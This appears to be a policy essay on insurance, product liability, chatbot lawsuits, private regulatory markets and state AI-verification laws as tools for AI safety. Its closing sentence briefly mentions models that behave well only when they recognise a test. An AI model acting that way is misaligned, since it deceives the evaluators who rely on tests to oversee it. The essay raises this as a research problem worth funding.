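Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover several hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. He doubts they would go much beyond $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers refuse. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

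The price of insurance alone would do little to make developers safer. In the $500 billion example, the safeguard costs $2 billion but would reduce the expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $18 million a year. Most of the benefit would have to come from inspections, required safeguards and shared research. A mutual insurer could do all of these well, but the companies it inspected would also own it. With only a few members, it might find it hard to refuse cover to one of them.

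Critics also doubt that insurers can judge how dangerous a particular developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff base this concern on cybersecurity, where insurers have struggled to tell which companies are well protected. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company's products are used, would discourage the company from expanding too quickly, and that insurers can require specific protections. Both replies are reasonable for known dangers, but insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought of. Before the attacks of September 2001, for example, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

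### What insurers cover in 2026

The existing insurance market mostly covers smaller losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies mainly on insurers' public statements, so an actual contract may cover less.

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Openly covered | Models that perform worse over time (Munich Re), false statements by chatbots (Armilla), help after deepfake fraud (Coalition) |
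| Unclear | AI-related losses under older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or employment disputes |
| Excluded | Harm from generative AI, under standard wording from Verisk that insurers can add to general liability policies |
| Very hard to insure privately | The failure of one model that many businesses use |

The last row is the hardest because insurers depend on customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay about $10 million a year, and if the accidents are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer will owe $1 billion. Leung and colleagues consider this the only really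 new insurance problem that AI creates.

Insurance exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A company without cover has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it good reason to be careful if it has the money to pay. But it also loses an insurer that might have inspected it. Trout found that existing policies almost always exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so insurers have little reason to study how AI might cause them.

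### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

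The directive deals with some gaps in ordinary liability. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology is so complex that this is excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the claim is likely to be true. A maker that still controls its product after sale can be liable for defects that appear later through an update or the system's own learning. Victims normally have up to ten years after the product goes on sale to bring a claim, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Companies can't avoid these rules through a contract with the user.

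The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a person who loses a job offer because of biased software would have to sue under another law. A company can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often can't explain why their models malfunction.

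A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence, including in cases of discrimination. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's failure to follow safety rules caused its system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

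### Chatbot lawsuits and Character.AI

In the United States, the most important cases so far concern chatbots and young people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the chatbot was a dangerously designed product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others.

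Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in November 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death.

These companies faced other pressures besides lawsuits. When Character.AI announced its ban, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, and American senators had just proposed a law against AI companions for minors. But the lawsuits produced much of the news coverage and revealed conversations the public would otherwise not have seen, so they probably helped change the products.

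The changes came too late for the families who sued. If liability had deterred the industry well, other companies would have acted as soon as they saw the first case. OpenAI introduced parental controls 11 months after Garcia sued Character.AI, and only after it faced a similar lawsuit.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of what the company was once worth. The court still has to approve the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will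 continue and users' data will go to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but the low price shows how little may be left for anyone with a claim against a failed AI company. Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. The families could also sue Google, but later victims may not have a second company to sue. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets usually doesn't take on its old debts, so the chatbot can keep operating even if its maker never pays everything it owes.

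## Public rules that work through private incentives

Lawsuits come after the harm, but governments can also use private incentives before anyone is hurt. They can set a safety goal and let companies compete to enforce it, or they can spend public money in ways that make safety more profitable.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments set the goals of regulation and private companies do most of the regulating. They thought officials would struggle to keep up with AI because most of the experts and money are in the industry. In 2017, Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total.

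Their main example is commercial drones. An attacker can fool a drone's image-recognition software by making tiny changes to what it sees. The scheme would deal with this in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks.
2. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licences. The government tests their methods before approving them.
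3. Every drone company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch later.
4. The regulator sets technical requirements for its clients. For example, it might test their software against attacks that it keeps secret. The government lets it fine clients that break its rules.
5. The government audits the results, partly by attempting attacks of its own. It can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if the clients do badly.

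Regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on how safe their clients must be, because they all have to achieve the outcome the government sets. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), keeps this requirement.

### What officials would still need to know

The scheme would spare officials a lot of technical work. Private regulators would design the tests and do most of the checking, and their fees would cover at least part of the cost. The government might have to supervise 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Engineers who now work on safety inside AI companies could leave to start their own regulators.

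Officials would still have to define the outcome and measure it, which is fairly easy for car crashes. Suppose the limit for self-driving cars is one serious crash per million miles, and each regulator's clients together drive 100 million miles a year. Clients at the limit would have about 100 serious crashes a year. If a lenient regulator's clients had about 200, the government would notice within a year.

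Judging regulators by their results is much harder when the harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has a 90 percent chance. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators by their methods, which takes the technical knowledge it was trying to do without.

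The market also needs enough customers. Clark and Hadfield accept that when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, those companies can't support several competing regulators. The scheme therefore suits drones or medical software better than the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies build.

### Competing to be lenient

A private regulator earns its money from the companies it regulates, and those companies may prefer a lenient one. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $20 million in fees by being lenient, but would lose a licence worth $100 million if the government found out. On average, it would profit from leniency whenever the chance of being caught was below 20 percent.

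Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, had this problem before the financial crisis of 2008. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers. Financial regulators had also written ratings into their rules, so some institutions could buy only bonds with good grades. Borrowers were in effect paying for permission to sell to those institutions, and could try another agency if they didn't like the grade.

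The credit rating agencies gave their top grade to many securities backed by risky mortgages, then downgraded whole classes of them to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield write that a congressional inquiry blamed the agencies squarely for the collapse, though the inquiry also blamed banks, regulators and excessive borrowing.

American regulators had approved the rating agencies without supervising them directly. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate their methods. The commission could hardly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many financial rules relied on the ratings. Clark and Hadfield also cite research finding that Standard & Poor's recovered from embarrassing errors by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

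Better supervision would probably have helped, but auditing the results might not have been enough. While house prices were rising, few borrowers defaulted, so a generous rating looked as accurate as a strict one. A private AI regulator's record could be just as misleading until the first catastrophe.

The failure of Boeing's 737 MAX was different because Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. Before 2004, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed engineers at each manufacturer to check aircraft on its behalf. The manufacturer paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the system that followed, the manufacturer chose and managed these people. In the 2014 fiscal year, one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of them but reviewed the work of only nine. When FAA staff recommended removing a Boeing administrator from the programme, their managers overruled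 them.

Clark and Hadfield would have given this work to an independent company. That would have been a real improvement, because its engineers would not have had to take orders from Boeing's managers. But if Boeing had been the company's main customer, the company might still have been reluctant to hold up a new aircraft, and the FAA would have needed enough inspectors to notice that reluctance.

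### Safeguards against leniency

Clark and Hadfield propose several safeguards, but most of them would be harder to apply to frontier developers.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Difficulty with frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from clients | Prevents conflicts of interest like Boeing's | Each client would provide a large share of the regulator's income |
| Power to revoke licences | Makes leniency expensive | The threat is weak if no other regulator could take over the clients |
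| Limits on market share | Stops one or two regulators from dominating | There may be too few clients to share out |
| Easy switching | Encourages better and cheaper methods | It also helps a developer find a lenient regulator |
| Licences from several countries | Makes it harder to capture the regulator's supervisors | Each country needs officials who can judge the work |

They also expect private regulators to report rivals that cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market, warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would behave well under a vigilant regulator, which would then have nothing to catch and so would not be paid. It is better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money if they miss something they should have found.

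Governments could go further and stop companies from choosing their own inspector. Economists tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. The economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the plants polluted less. Assigning inspectors would give up some of the competition that Clark and Hadfield want, but that seems a good trade for catastrophic risks.

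### SB 813 and other attempts at a law

An early version of California's SB 813 offered AI developers legal protection if they had their models privately certified. The state's Attorney General would have approved the certifiers. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to BillTrack50. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that certification could become a "strategic asset" for developers.

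The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom, the organisation behind it, planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", so California has none yet. Developers will not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer gets neither immunity nor a presumption that it was careful. The protection is small, because the developer could probably have shown the court such an audit without this law.

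Stronger protection would attract more developers, but it might reward them more for being certified than for making their systems safer. If certification cut a developer's expected damages by $30 million, the developer would pay $20 million for it even if the model remained just as dangerous. The developer would also prefer the least demanding verifier, and victims would lose the compensation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. California has avoided that danger but has given developers little reason to volunteer.

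SB 813 lets a verifier charge the developer market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The rule is useful, but a disappointed developer can still hire another verifier next time. Outside investigators may depend on developers in other ways too. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face cost $400,000 in tokens and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. Investigators who need this much help have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though this doesn't show that METR was biased.

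Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, it will require auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits needed for compliance with California law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade association objected that they would create a separate Californian system before national and international standards were ready.

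Other legislatures have taken up the idea in different forms.

| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813: criteria for verifiers, voluntary for developers | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California | AB 1405: compulsory registration of auditors | Signed; registry due by January 2029 |
| Illinois | SB 315: yearly independent audits of frontier developers | Signed |
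| Virginia | HB 797: study of verifiers and whether to license them | Signed in April; report due by 1 November 2026 |
| Connecticut | HB 5222: voluntary pilot programme | Passed by the legislature |
| United States | FRONTIER Act: licences for competing verifiers | Introduced in July, not passed |

Illinois has gone furthest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that frontier developers there must publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. But a developer that writes its own framework has a lot of influence over what the auditor checks, whereas under Clark and Hadfield's scheme the government would set the goal.

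The FRONTIER Act is closer to their full scheme. According to a statement by Fathom carried by Webull, it would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and allow the government to revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved inadequate. Its goal is the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", where "adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate" in the EU's AI Act. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

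### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A safety rule can also go wrong when everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a client that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first brings the system to a safety level *β*₀, and the client then raises it to *β*₁. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. In the simplest version, with equal shares, their profits are:

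Developer: 0.5*β*₁ − *β*₀²

Client: 0.5*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more a company does. Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50.

Now suppose the government requires the client's finished product to reach 0.49, just below its current safety level of 0.50. The developer can then do no safety work at all, because the client has to reach 0.49 whatever it receives from the developer. The client still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and safety falls to 0.49. The table shows this case and two others.

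| Rule | Developer's safety work | Client's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Client must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Client must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, client 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The damage can be much larger than 0.01. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 leads the developer to stop its safety work, so the product is only as safe as the rule requires. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, so the rule has no effect.

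The last row shows that a stronger rule covering both companies can double safety and make both of them more profitable. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because the companies need a law to make their promises believable to each other. Without one, once the developer had reached 0.50, the client would make more money by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would then earn less than it did without a deal.

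The harmful effect depends on several assumptions. The two companies must share revenue, and both must do some safety work even without the rule. The companies agree on their shares before doing the work, so the developer loses nothing when the client's costs rise. Laufer and colleagues prove the result for costs that grow with the square of the work, though they expect it to hold for some other steeply rising costs. They also assume that everyone obeys the rule or leaves the market.

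The effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's later model of competing client firms. Each extra training example costs the same in that model, so clients make up any shortfall the developer leaves, and a legal minimum below the total they aim for changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a client that faces no rule adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the total depends on the developer. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee after training the model, and clients will pay less for a model that needs more work. Competition affects the total clients aim for, but these differences in costs and timing matter more for whether a weak rule backfires.

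Nobody has tested which model describes the AI industry better, but a government can easily guard against the problem. In the example, requiring the developer to reach at least 0.25 would keep final safety at 0.50 even if the client's minimum were 0.49. Rules that cover only the companies using AI models are therefore riskier than rules that also cover the developers.

### Government purchasing and subsidies

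Governments are also customers, and they can refuse to buy AI systems that don't meet a safety standard. Suppose a developer would have to spend $30 million to meet the standard and would make $40 million from public contracts. It would have a good reason to comply even if none of its other customers cared about safety. If it sells everyone the same model, those customers get the safer one too. But it could make a separate version for the government, so the contract should require the same safeguards in the developer's other products.

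Public buyers would need a reliable way to check compliance. Citizen Portal reports that a witness at an Ohio hearing on a bill for independent verification said public schools and health-care purchasers might prefer suppliers with a verification mark. These buyers often lack the expertise to test a model themselves, so a trustworthy mark would be particularly useful.

Purchasing has less influence over the largest developers. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract was worth little more than 1 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Purchasing also promotes safety only if the buyer wants more of it, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits.

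Subsidies reduce the safety tax directly, but paying companies to be careful could be very expensive in a race. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a prize of 100, a firm gained 23 by cutting its tests while its rival tested fully. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the government would have to pay each firm more than $23 billion to make full testing the better choice whatever its rival did.

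Research that makes testing faster is a better use of public money. It reduces what a firm gains by skipping tests, and once researchers publish a method, every developer can use it. No single developer has a good reason to pay the full cost of research that also helps its competitors. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. That is enough to support useful projects, but tiny compared with what developers spend on making their models more capable.

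The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In Tsoy's model, subsidising clients makes products safer, but a modest subsidy to the developer may just let clients do less safety work. Clients have little reason to work on catastrophic risks, so most of the money for those should go to developers or independent researchers.

Some subsidies will pay for work that companies would have done anyway. For example, OpenAI had a commercial reason to develop the training method behind InstructGPT, because it made the model more useful. Public funders can waste less money by choosing problems that customers won't pay to solve, such as how to tell whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.
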